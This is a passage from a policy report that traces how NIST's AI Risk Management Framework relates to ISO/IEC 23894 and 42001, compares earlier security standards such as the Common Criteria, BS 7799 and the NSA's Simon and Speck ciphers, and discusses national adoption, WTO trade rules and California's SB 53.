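3. SC 42's experts knew NIST's version, for instance because they cited it or worked with NIST staff.
4. The resemblance is specific, such as the same list in the same order.

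### The three documents

Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as beSpacific's *NIST AI 100-1 Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes. The framework is voluntary, applies to any industry and divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation builds a culture of risk management. Under Map, it establishes an AI system's context and identifies its risks. Under Measure, it assesses and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to deal with first and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept them. Each function contains numbered outcomes, such as Map 1.1.

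ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is also guidance. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from 2018, and readers need both documents. It adds nothing about AI to three of ISO 31000's eight principles. For the other five it gives extra advice, such as that organisations should watch for new risks because some AI systems keep changing as they learn.

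ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an auditor can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must set an AI policy, decide which risks are acceptable, assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and recording where data came from. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

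### Which text came first

| Date | Document | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 42001 | Preliminary work begins |
| October 2020 | 42001 | SC 42 approves the project plan |
| July 2021 | AI RMF | NIST asks the public for information |
| December 2021 | AI RMF | Concept paper |
| 21 January 2022 | 23894 | Enquiry draft |
| March 2022 | AI RMF | First full draft |
| August 2022 | AI RMF | Second draft |
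| 9 November 2022 | 42001 | Enquiry draft |
| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF | Version 1.0 |
| 6 February 2023 | 23894 | Publication |
| 6 October 2023 | 42001 | Final vote opens |
| 18 December 2023 | 42001 | Publication |

The first and last dates for 42001, and the date of its enquiry draft, come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). The Hub's record for 23894, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), begins with the enquiry draft. SC 42 must have approved the 23894 project well before January 2022, because its experts had to agree on a working text before issuing that draft.

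Version 1.0 of the AI RMF came too late to influence 23894. The standard's text was already complete when NIST released the framework, and ISO and IEC published the standard eleven days later, according to IEC (2023). NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), released the same day as the framework, compares it with the final draft of the standard.

NIST's earlier drafts could have had some influence, because national bodies were still commenting on 23894 in 2022 and an American expert could have proposed wording from the March draft. But SC 42 had settled the basic design by then. *Proposed ISO Standard on Risk Management of AI*, by the law firm CMS, described the enquiry draft as already incorporating ISO 31000. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 23894* (2022) lists twelve documents that the draft referred to, all from ISO or ISO/IEC.

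The AI RMF had a better chance of influencing 42001 than 23894. British comments on the 42001 enquiry draft were due on 2 January 2023, so commenters could use NIST's second draft but not version 1.0. SC 42 had about eight months between the release of version 1.0 and the opening of the final vote, whose dates appear in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). That was enough time to add or revise passages, though the enquiry draft was already written.

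### Citations in both directions

SC 42 used the framework in those eight months. India adopted 42001 without changes, and a note in its edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), refers readers to the AI RMF for a description of the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle. The bibliography cites version 1.0 with an access date of 17 April 2023, so SC 42 must have added or updated the citation after the enquiry draft.

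The same note contains the best evidence that a concept moved from NIST to SC 42. It calls for an organisation to work out its role in relation to an AI system and lists six broad roles, from providers to regulators, which come from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard. Within the role of "AI producer", 22989 names only developers as a distinct group, but 42001 names ten groups, which correspond to the ten groups of tasks in Appendix A of the AI RMF. The last five are in the same order: human factors, domain expertise, impact assessment, procurement, and governance and oversight.

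This list meets all four conditions. NIST published its version before SC 42 settled the final draft of 42001, the older ISO/IEC source lacks the detail, the note cites NIST, and the match is too close to be a coincidence. However, the list has little practical effect. It may help a company interpret the standard, because an organisation's role can determine which requirements apply to it, but a note imposes no requirement, and a company could obtain a certificate without reading the AI RMF. The only document 42001 makes essential to its own requirements is ISO/IEC 22989.

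NIST also borrowed from ISO. NIST says the AI RMF takes account of and cites international standards. Its definition of risk management, for example, comes from ISO 31000. Its definition of an AI system seems to combine two older ones, which NIST has since listed alongside it. The definition in the 2020 Act includes the phrase about predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", and the one in ISO/IEC 22989 describes an "engineered" system that generates outputs.

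NIST said in March 2026 that standards had explicitly referenced the AI RMF. ISO/IEC 42001 is a confirmed example. Other standards that NIST has compared with the framework, such as ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, count as examples only if their own texts cite it.

### Structure and definitions

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clauses of ISO 31000, and 42001 uses the structure that ISO requires for all management system standards, so neither is organised around NIST's four functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The main clauses of 42001 cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A company with a certified information security system will recognise the order and many of the sentences.

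The definitions in 42001 have similar origins. When SC 42 borrowed a definition, it usually credited the source. It took "control" from ISO 31000, "governing body" from a standard on managing information technology, and "information security" from the ISO/IEC 27000 series. It did not credit NIST for any of the definitions.

NIST's ideas could still have entered the AI passages within this older structure. For example, 23894 advises organisations to discuss an AI system's harms and benefits with varied internal and external groups. The AI RMF similarly recommends collecting feedback from people outside the team that built the system. But the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 had already called for involving stakeholders, so the advice in both texts could have come from there.

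### NIST's staff in SC 42

NIST's experts could have brought ideas into SC 42 without being cited. But the agency's 2026 list of its SC 42 projects does not show who wrote particular passages of 23894 or 42001 several years earlier. ANSI's role as secretariat does not show this either, because a secretariat administers the committee's work and does not decide what the experts write.

Even a full attendance list would show only that SC 42's experts had access to NIST's thinking. It would not show which text came first, because the same experts could also have brought ideas from SC 42 back to NIST. Stronger evidence would be an American comment proposing a passage, together with drafts from before and after SC 42 considered it, but ISO does not normally publish such comments.

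NIST could make future transfers easier to prove by publishing each version of the zero drafts it submits, marking the passages it wants SC 42 to adopt, and later reporting which ones SC 42 adopted.

### Why a crosswalk does not prove influence

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. A company that already follows the AI RMF can use one to find the related clauses of 42001 and avoid repeating work. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists comparisons with ISO/IEC standards, guidance from Japan, Korea and Singapore, and the EU's proposed AI Act, among others. NIST checks submitted crosswalks for accuracy, but does not endorse the other documents or guarantee that either text covers everything in the other.

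Organizations other than NIST supplied most of the crosswalks between its framework and ISO/IEC standards. Microsoft supplied the one for 42001. INCITS/AI, the American committee for SC 42, supplied the one for 42005 and a crosswalk for 23894 that replaced NIST's original. These tables show which passages their compilers considered similar, and most were compiled after both texts existed.

One crosswalk on the list compares the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 5338, on the AI life cycle, and ISO/IEC 5339, on AI applications. It states that the framework and the two standards "were developed independently" with some shared foundations in ISO/IEC 22989 (NIST), so neither standard was derived directly from the framework. The crosswalk still matches life-cycle stages, stakeholders and several characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it identifies no counterpart in 5339 for two of the AI RMF's characteristics,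 safety and privacy.

An older common source can also explain a match. NIST's (2025) revised crosswalk for 23894 partly matches Govern to clause 5.3, "Integration", which consists only of an instruction to follow clause 5.3 of ISO 31000. The AI RMF could not have influenced the ISO 31000 clause, because ISO published it almost five years earlier.

Some matches are also very loose. Microsoft's table, hosted by NIST, pairs one passage of 42001 on assessing how AI affects individuals with at least 16 outcomes in the AI RMF, ranging from having a diverse team to recording the risks that remain after treatment. All of these relate in some way to effects on people, but SC 42 did not need 16 parts of the AI RMF to write one passage.

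The looseness of the mapping matters more for safety. Measure 2.6 calls for an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe, its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and it can fail safely. Microsoft matched this to clauses of 42001 on risk assessment, verification, monitoring and event logs. A company could keep logs and monitor its model as those clauses require without ever showing that the model fails safely. Anyone who treated Measure 2.6 and those clauses as equivalent would overestimate what a 42001 certificate proves.

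### Tracing impact assessment through the texts

All three documents cover the effects of AI on people outside the organisation. Under the AI RMF, a bank that wants to use an AI system to approve loans would record the possible benefits and harms to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, then estimate the likelihood and size of each. This work is spread across several outcomes, mainly under the Map function.

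Under ISO/IEC 23894, the bank would analyse the effects on applicants and society alongside the risks to itself, as part of its ordinary risk management.

Under 42001, the bank must have a formal process for impact assessment. It must consider how people will use the system, how they might foreseeably misuse it, the social setting and local law. It must document the result, use it in its risk assessment, and repeat the exercise at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. The standard's guidance suggests looking at people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, and mentions access to loans as an example of a social effect.

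| Document | Where impact assessment belongs | Whose interests it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Spread across several outcomes | Individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet | Voluntary |
| 23894 | Part of general risk analysis | The organisation, individuals, groups and societies | Guidance |
| 42001 | A separate process that informs risk assessment | Individuals, groups and societies | Required for conformity |

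The resemblance is real, but impact assessment is much older than NIST's framework. American environmental law has required federal agencies to assess the effects of major projects since 1970. In 2017, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 29134, a standard on privacy impact assessment, and the enquiry draft of 23894 referred to it. SC 42 therefore knew of a suitable model before NIST released its first full draft.

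The details support the same conclusion. ISO/IEC 42001 treats environmental damage as one kind of effect on society, while the AI RMF lists the planet separately. SC 42's definition of an AI system impact assessment has no credited source, which suggests that its own experts wrote it. The subcommittee was also planning a whole standard on these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005. NIST's roadmap for the AI RMF, written while 42001 was still a draft, already lists 42005 as a new proposal with which NIST wanted to align its work, so in this case NIST was following SC 42.

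Impact assessment therefore fails the second and fourth conditions. NIST's drafts may have encouraged SC 42 to give the subject more attention, but there is no sign that the concept came from the drafts.

### A weak precedent for frontier safety tests

The record for 23894 is consistent with two groups separately adapting the same general standard to AI at about the same time. For 42001, the exchange was limited. SC 42 took a list of roles from NIST, while NIST relied on ISO's definitions and tried to keep its framework compatible with SC 42's plans. Someone with access to the committee's comments might find more borrowing, but the main structure of both standards came from ISO.

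The AI RMF also did not follow the two-step route. NIST wrote it for use in the United States, no allied network agreed on a common version, and no national body submitted it to SC 42 as a draft standard. Even if SC 42 had copied much of it, the case would not show whether ten governments can negotiate a text and then get it through ISO/IEC without losing its substance. It does show that a committee can quickly adopt part of a published framework. ISO/IEC published 42001 less than eleven months after NIST released version 1.0, because work on the standard was already well advanced. An institute that wants to influence an existing project can try to do so between the enquiry draft and the final vote.

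Risk management was also easier to standardise than frontier model testing. SC 42 could start from ISO 31000, which organisations already used for other risks. There is no comparable general standard for testing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Unlike risk guidance, some of the most useful frontier tests also contain dangerous information.

The committee could also leave the hardest judgements to the organisations using 42001, which decide for themselves which risks are acceptable and write their own criteria for verifying a system. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation, not a detailed examination of specific applications. A frontier developer could therefore meet it while using weak tests for dangerous capabilities, provided its procedures and records were in order. A standard for the tests themselves would have to specify what evidence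 is adequate, which would give countries and companies more to disagree about.

In a 2024 review of the field, Fort noted that standards bodies had so far concentrated on AI in general, and cited ISO/IEC's risk guidance and the AI RMF as signs of a shift towards standards for processes and management. These two texts are a fair precedent for the procedural parts of frontier safety, such as assigning responsibility for an evaluation, recording its limits and reviewing the results after a model changes. NIST's zero draft on testing and evaluation is mostly procedural in this sense. An earlier security standard that required specific technical evidence would be a closer precedent for a test of whether an AI agent can break into a network, or for a threshold at which a developer must stop.

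## How earlier security standards from allied governments fared at ISO/IEC

Six governments wrote the Common Criteria together in the 1990s, and it became an ISO/IEC standard after long preparation. The British standard BS 7799 also became one, although several of Britain's closest allies tried to delay it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried for three and a half years to add two ciphers to an ISO/IEC standard but failed. All three cases involved SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee that handles information security as SC 42 handles AI.

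### The Common Criteria

A customer cannot see whether an operating system keeps one user's files from another, so in the 1980s governments began to have products evaluated against written criteria. The United States issued the first set, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes it as part of a longer shift in American policy, from funding research on secure systems to evaluating commercial products. Four European countries then combined their own criteria, and Canada wrote another set. A company that sold in several of these markets could face a separate evaluation in each.

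| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1983 | The United States issues the Orange Book |
| 1990 | ISO starts work on international evaluation criteria |
| 1991 | The European Commission publishes the joint criteria of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom |
| Early 1993 | Canada publishes its criteria; NIST and the NSA publish a draft that mixes North American and European ideas |
| June 1993 | The governments begin drafting common criteria |
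| January 1996 | Version 1.0 appears for comment |
| May 1998 | Version 2.0 appears after two years of review and trials |
| 1998 | Governments sign the first arrangement to recognise each other's certificates |
| 1999 | ISO and IEC publish version 2.1 as ISO/IEC 15408 |
| May 2000 | A broader recognition arrangement replaces the first |
| 2001 | China issues the text as a national standard |

EBSCO gives the date the joint drafting began, and the American evaluation scheme's *CC Documentation* gives the dates of the two main versions. The official Common Criteria website dates version 1.0 to 1994, perhaps because that date refers to an earlier draft.

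The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* list the editorial board's six members, who came from NIST, the NSA, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The board had to align four existing sets of criteria, so the governments settled their main differences before anyone outside the group voted.

The governments agreed on a common way of writing requirements but left the choice of requirements open. A group of customers can write a protection profile, which states what a type of product, such as a firewall, must do. A vendor writes a security target, which states what its own product does, and a laboratory checks the product against it at one of seven levels of rigour. Countries that disagreed about how secure a firewall should be could still use the same standard, because each could write its own profile.

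SC 27 already wanted a text like the Common Criteria, having set up a working group on evaluation criteria in 1990. According to NIST, ISO experts helped complete the Common Criteria. ISO and IEC published the standard within nineteen months of version 2.0. The Common Criteria was more a mature draft for an existing project than a new proposal.

According to the official website, the governments sought ISO status to bring in more contributors and win international endorsement. They kept their own series, issuing further major versions in 2005, 2006 and 2022. NIST, by contrast, does not plan to keep its own version of a zero draft after submitting it.

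Any national body may adopt ISO/IEC 15408, and China did so as GB/T 18336. The recognition arrangement is a separate agreement in which governments accept each other's certificates, so that laboratories do not have to repeat work already done in another country. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first signatories. China has not joined, so the United States and France do not automatically accept Chinese certificates, even though the Chinese standard is nearly the same as the ISO/IEC one.

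Recognition is limited within the group too. Some members accept certificates but do not issue any. The 2000 arrangement covered only the lower four of the seven levels, and in 2014 the members reduced general recognition to the lowest two, with exceptions for products tested against jointly written profiles. SC 42 could likewise standardise a procedure for evaluating models, and the Network could decide separately whose results to accept.

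### BS 7799 and the 27000 series

BS 7799 covers how an organisation manages information security: who is responsible for it, who may enter the computer room, how staff get access to data and how the business recovers from a failure. It grew out of a code of practice that the British government and companies wrote in 1993. BSI published the first edition, *Information security management*, in 1995. Britain offered the standard to ISO in the summer of 1996, but the members narrowly rejected it.

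Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law in BS 7799 and published the text as a joint standard. The Netherlands adopted the whole standard and was certifying organisations by early 1997, before Britain had its own certification scheme. BSI published a revised edition in 1999 and, that October, submitted Part 1, the code of practice, through ISO/IEC's fast-track procedure. Part 1 won the required majority in a ballot that closed in August 2000. ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000) reported that a South African committee had been writing a national code based on BS 7799 since early that year.

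At a JTC 1 meeting in Tromsø in November 2000, opponents then tried to have publication suspended until the new standard was consistent with TR 13335, an existing series of ISO/IEC technical reports on the same subject. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2000) records how each country voted.

| Position on suspending publication | Countries |
|---|---|
| For (7) | Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, United States |
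| Against (8) | Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Abstained (4) | China, New Zealand, Portugal, Switzerland |

The motion to suspend publication failed, and ISO/IEC 17799 came out on 1 December. Of the countries now in the Network, five voted for the motion and only Australia sided with Britain. The votes probably reflected what each country already used. Australia and the Netherlands had worked with the British text for years, while Canada, Germany and the United States had competing documents, as CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* points out.

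Some critics objected more to the document's status than to its content. Alicia Clay of NIST told CIO that many national bodies would gladly have accepted it as a technical report, which carries less weight than a standard. Others said it had been approved hastily, was unevenly written and gave too little advice on how to carry out its recommendations. SC Media's *ISO 17799* describes complaints that the fast track had left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) says the text lacked the depth to support certification.

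The Americans nevertheless joined the revision. Clay explained that if anything came of the standard, they wanted it to be "something U.S. business can live with". At Tromsø, JTC 1 also unanimously reminded the central office that processed fast-tracked drafts to check that future ones did not contradict existing standards.

Work on the revision began in Oslo in April 2001, according to Secureframe, and the second edition appeared in June 2005. It had grown from 71 pages to 115, as the catalogue entry from ISO (2005) shows. Britain had obtained an international standard fourteen months after proposing it, but the committee took another four and a half years to produce a version that it had properly negotiated. ISO and IEC renumbered the standard 27002 in 2007. The 2022 edition cut the number of security controls from 114 to 93 and added eleven new ones, according to BSI's *What's new about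 ISO/IEC 27002:2022?*

The commercial success came from Part 2, which contains requirements that an auditor can check. BSI had left it out of the fast-track proposal. Pinsent Masons' *ISO 27001* explains that it became the basis for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Demand was slow at first. Ezingeard and Birchall's *Information Security Standards* studied 18 certified British companies, a fifth of all those certified at the time, which implies a total of about ninety. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, reports that by 2024 more than 500,000 organisations in over 91 countries had received certificates over 25 years. Humphries leads the responsible working group and so has an interest in the standard's success, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) also reports that 27001 ranks third in ISO's survey of management system standards.

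British officials backed a security certification scheme called c:cure, which emphasised technical rigour and competed with a cheaper, generic scheme that had international recognition. *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) found that organisations resisted c:cure and that its backers had no means of compelling them to adopt it. The government withdrew its support in October 2000. A rigorous certificate for frontier developers could lose to an easier one in the same way, unless a regulator or large customers insisted on it.

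### Simon and Speck

A block cipher scrambles fixed-size blocks of data with a secret key. In 2011 the NSA began designing two families of block ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power, and it published them in 2013. The US national body proposed them to SC 27 in autumn 2014. The NSA told the committee that the aim was to let the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the commercial market. The standard they were meant to join already contained two alternatives, the lightweight ciphers PRESENT and CLEFIA, according to ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*.

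The proposal came when the NSA was already suspected of having built a back door into Dual EC, a random number generator used in encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had strengthened that suspicion. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, by Ashur and Luykx, notes that ISO had standardised Dual EC in November 2005, before NIST did. The two cryptographers took part in the SC 27 discussions and opposed the NSA's handling of the project. They recall that at a 2015 meeting in Jaipur, an NSA expert who had also worked on Dual EC called it the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised. The minutes omit this exchange, so the account rests on their memory.

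Most of the opposition came from countries friendly to the United States. In the first consultation, Germany and Norway objected, while Russia joined the United States in support. Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them, according to The Japan Times (2017). iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* mentions that the American delegation included NSA officials, which probably did not ease these concerns.

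The critics asked for a design rationale, a document in which designers explain which attacks they tried and why they think the cipher resists them. They particularly wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds, which is how many times the cipher repeats its scrambling step. Researchers usually break versions with fewer rounds first. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks a 30-round version, the remaining 10 rounds give it a security margin of 25%.

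In 2015 one of the designers told the committee that providing a rationale was not their job. They published one in 2017, but most of its security analysis summarised outsiders' work. The rationale put the security margin above 25% for every version. The committee's experts combined the NSA's own figures and calculated margins between 12.5% and 27.8% for all but the smallest version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The designers replied that one of their figures for Simon had been far too cautious, and halved it.

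The experts then asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that researchers later published, and whether it knew of any others. The project's editors, who were NSA designers, refused to answer. The agency attested in a paper for the committee that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit the ciphers, but nobody outside the agency could check this.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
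|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The draft needed two-thirds of the vote to advance. As concessions, the NSA removed the versions with 48-bit blocks before the first ballot and everything below 128 bits after it. This addressed a real weakness of small blocks, but it also removed the versions on which the agency had based its efficiency claims, and it left the request for a rationale unanswered. The second ballot passed the threshold, but the objections continued, so the committee asked for a third. The second ballot's margin would also have been too narrow to pass a later enquiry vote.

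In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the decision. The experts said they had based it on a lack of confidence in the ciphers and were not judging the ciphers' quality.

Seven months later, ISO published both ciphers in standards for radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in the tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* presents this as an important application. A different JTC 1 subcommittee, SC 31, is responsible for those standards. One committee's refusal therefore does not bind another, and a sponsor can sometimes get a narrower use accepted.

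### Time, openness and trust

| | Common Criteria | BS 7799, Part 1 | Simon and Speck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public text to ISO/IEC publication | Three to four years | Nearly six years, including one rejection | Over five years, and for RFID only |
| Design record | Drafts open to comment and trial | Full text public and in use abroad | Ciphers public, rationale late and incomplete |
| Changes by outsiders | Two years of review | Eight minor changes before publication, a major revision afterwards | Removal of all versions with blocks under 128 bits |
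| Eventual uptake | National adoption, including China; certificates recognised among members | Worldwide use; mass certification against the related 27001 | Standards for RFID tags |

The history suggests that the estimates for NIST's zero drafts are optimistic. The Common Criteria took at least five and a half years from the start of joint drafting in June 1993, and BS 7799 took nearly six years from its first edition. Both took longer than the 52 months estimated for a zero draft that SC 42 reopens almost completely. SC 42 now has stricter deadlines, but they limit only the time a standard spends in committee.

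Openness does not explain all the differences either. Anyone could read BS 7799, and several allies that had read it opposed it because they disliked the text and the procedure. They did not suspect Britain of hiding anything. A company can judge for itself whether locking the server room or keeping backups makes sense, whoever recommends it.

Outsiders who cannot check what a sponsor knows will accept its standard only if they trust the sponsor. A cipher's designer may know of a weakness that nobody else has found and that the specification does not reveal. A full rationale could not have proved that no secret attack existed, but it would have reduced how much the committee had to trust the NSA. After Dual EC, the committee was unwilling to extend the trust needed without one.

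Some material in frontier AI texts, such as rules on reporting which model and tools an evaluator used, resembles BS 7799 because a sceptical delegate can assess it by reading it. Other material, such as a danger threshold that rests on secret questions or classified benchmarks, resembles Simon and Speck. To accept such a threshold, SC 42 would have to trust the government proposing it, which SC 27 refused to do with the NSA.

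### Warning signs for a submitter

A sponsor can often see trouble coming before the decisive vote.

- Experts request the same evidence at meeting after meeting. The NSA's editors told them that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made, which turned a technical question into a dispute about fairness. A sponsor that cannot release the evidence should withdraw the part that depends on it.
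- The designers also edit the draft and rule on comments about their own work. For the revision of ISO/IEC 17799, SC 27 paired a British editor with one from Germany, which had voted to suspend publication. Sponsors of an allied text could offer a critic the same role from the beginning.
- Close partners have competing documents. They may support cooperation in general and still vote against a text that displaces their own. The sponsor should settle contradictions with them before the ballot.
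- Most members abstain. In the first ballot on Simon and Speck, 26 countries abstained and 23 voted. Many national bodies lacked the expertise to judge, so a few well-informed opponents could decide the outcome.
- Each concession removes something useful without answering the main objection.

Early use by other countries is a better sign that they will back a standard than promises of support. The Dutch and Australians had no part in writing BS 7799, but their experience with it gave them a reason to defend it in Tromsø. The Network could build similar support by helping a few non-members use its benchmark guidance before anyone proposes it to SC 42.

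### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

Because a cipher does not change, researchers in 2018 were attacking the same version of Simon that the NSA had published in 2013. Every failed attack added to the evidence, so the committee knew more after each delay. By contrast, delay weakens the evidence about a frontier model, because the developer may replace the model while evaluators are still studying it. SC 27 spent three and a half years on two fixed designs, about five times as long as AI models took to outgrow the UK institute's cyber ranges.

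The Common Criteria allow for changes to a product, but not at the pace of frontier AI development. A certificate covers a particular version of a product, and a vendor that changes the product has to show that the change does not affect security or submit it for evaluation again. That can work for a smart card or a firewall. A frontier developer may update a model, its tools and its safeguards several times before a laboratory completes a full evaluation, so governments would often be recognising each other's certificates for versions no longer in use. Rapid change is less of a problem for management standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which has had editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022 and remained useful between them because it mostly specifies how an organisation runs its security.

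Frontier AI evaluators also have a different task from Common Criteria laboratories, which check claims that the vendor has written down. A frontier evaluator often looks for abilities that the developer never specified and may not know about. The result depends on how much skill and computing power the evaluator applies, so two competent laboratories could follow the same standard and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

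The reasons for secrecy also differ. Explaining the design of Simon and Speck would have given an attacker little help if the ciphers were sound, but some frontier AI tests are dangerous to publish however good they are. National institutes therefore have a stronger reason to withhold evidence than the NSA had, but delegates will find it no easier to tell whether the evidence supports the claim.

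Finally, anyone with a computer could try to break Simon and Speck, and academics on several continents did, but few outsiders can examine an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards off. The sponsors of an allied text would therefore have to organise independent scrutiny themselves. They could, for instance, ask laboratories in countries outside the Network to apply the draft procedure to an openly released model and publish any differences in their results.

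## Getting the published standard used worldwide

ISO and IEC publish standards but cannot make anyone use them. National bodies decide whether to issue a standard nationally, legislators and customers decide whether to cite it, and companies decide whether to change how they work. ISO/IEC's AI standards have spread most easily where these decisions require little effort or money.

### National adoption

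A national body can issue an ISO/IEC text as its own standard with little more than a translation and a new cover. India and China have done this with ISO/IEC 42001, China in 2024 under the number GB/T 45081. Neither country belongs to the Network, and together they have about a third of the world's population. It would probably be hard to get the same official endorsement there for an allied guideline.

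CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, can adopt an international standard as a European one. Their members in 34 countries must then issue it and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They have done this with ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management.

Adoption does not oblige any company to follow the standard. The "T" in GB/T marks a Chinese standard as recommended. To compel companies to label AI-generated content, China wrote its own mandatory standard, GB 45438, which took effect in September 2025.

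### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) normally requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. In slides published by JTC 1, Locks (2023) notes an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate, and adds that members may choose their own level of protection. If a safety rule follows the relevant international standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that challenges the rule has to prove otherwise.

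The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO's TBT committee adopted six principles for writing them:

- Openness: bodies from every WTO member can take part at each stage.
- Transparency: outsiders get early notice of new work and time to comment.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no country or supplier and tries to reconcile objections.
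- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real regulatory or market need.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- Development: the body helps developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016) argues that, under this decision, whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, not on the name of the body. ASTM, the American standards organisation that published his article, benefits from that reading because it wants other countries to recognise its own standards. But the WTO's judges have also looked closely at process.

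In a case decided in 2012, Mexico challenged the American rules for labelling tuna as "dolphin-safe". It argued that the United States should have used a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, disagreed because countries could join that agreement only by invitation, and the existing parties had to approve each invitation by consensus. Mexico could not show that WTO members who asked for an invitation would automatically get one, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Tuna* (2012) explains.

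The Network also admits members by invitation, so its July 2026 guidance would probably fail the same test. The Network's small output would not disqualify it, because the Appellate Body accepted that a body could qualify after issuing a single standard. A government may still base a regulation on the Network's guidance, but it would have to defend the regulation without the presumption, and no other WTO member would have to use the guidance. The Network could remove this obstacle by letting any WTO member join, but it would lose the small membership that helps it agree quickly.

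Trade law may help least with frontier models themselves. The TBT Agreement covers products, but most customers use frontier models over the internet. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that generative AI should generally count as a service. The WTO's services agreement also refers to international standards, but its provisions on them are weaker. The TBT Agreement would still apply to a robot or medical device that contains AI.

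Enforcement is also slow and uncertain. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing government has been able to stall many rulings by appealing. The agreement is more useful to a ministry that wants to justify citing an ISO/IEC standard than to one that wants to force another country to use it.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI refers to standards in general without specifying any. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus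 best practices". The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards. A company could probably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC's standards and found them unsuitable. But a company must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promises in its framework to test models according to a named standard, the Attorney General can enforce that promise. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so damage to the company's reputation may matter more.

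An ISO/IEC text could also enter the law through the rules on incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's reporting form has to include only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services may instead accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict.

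SC 42's data format for incidents would not qualify by itself because it is not a federal document. But NIST could issue guidance that uses the format and adds California's deadlines. If the state designated that guidance, a developer could follow it in place of California's own reporting rules. A developer that chose to do so and then failed to meet the guidance would break state law. California's reports would also be easier to compare with those from other countries that use the format.

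The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider widely accepted national and international standards, so it would soon consider a standard that offered a better measure than computing power.

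New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that none of California's current laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. A separate California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If those criteria cite an ISO/IEC testing standard, auditors will have a reason to learn it even though no developer has to hire them. In September 2026 the governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

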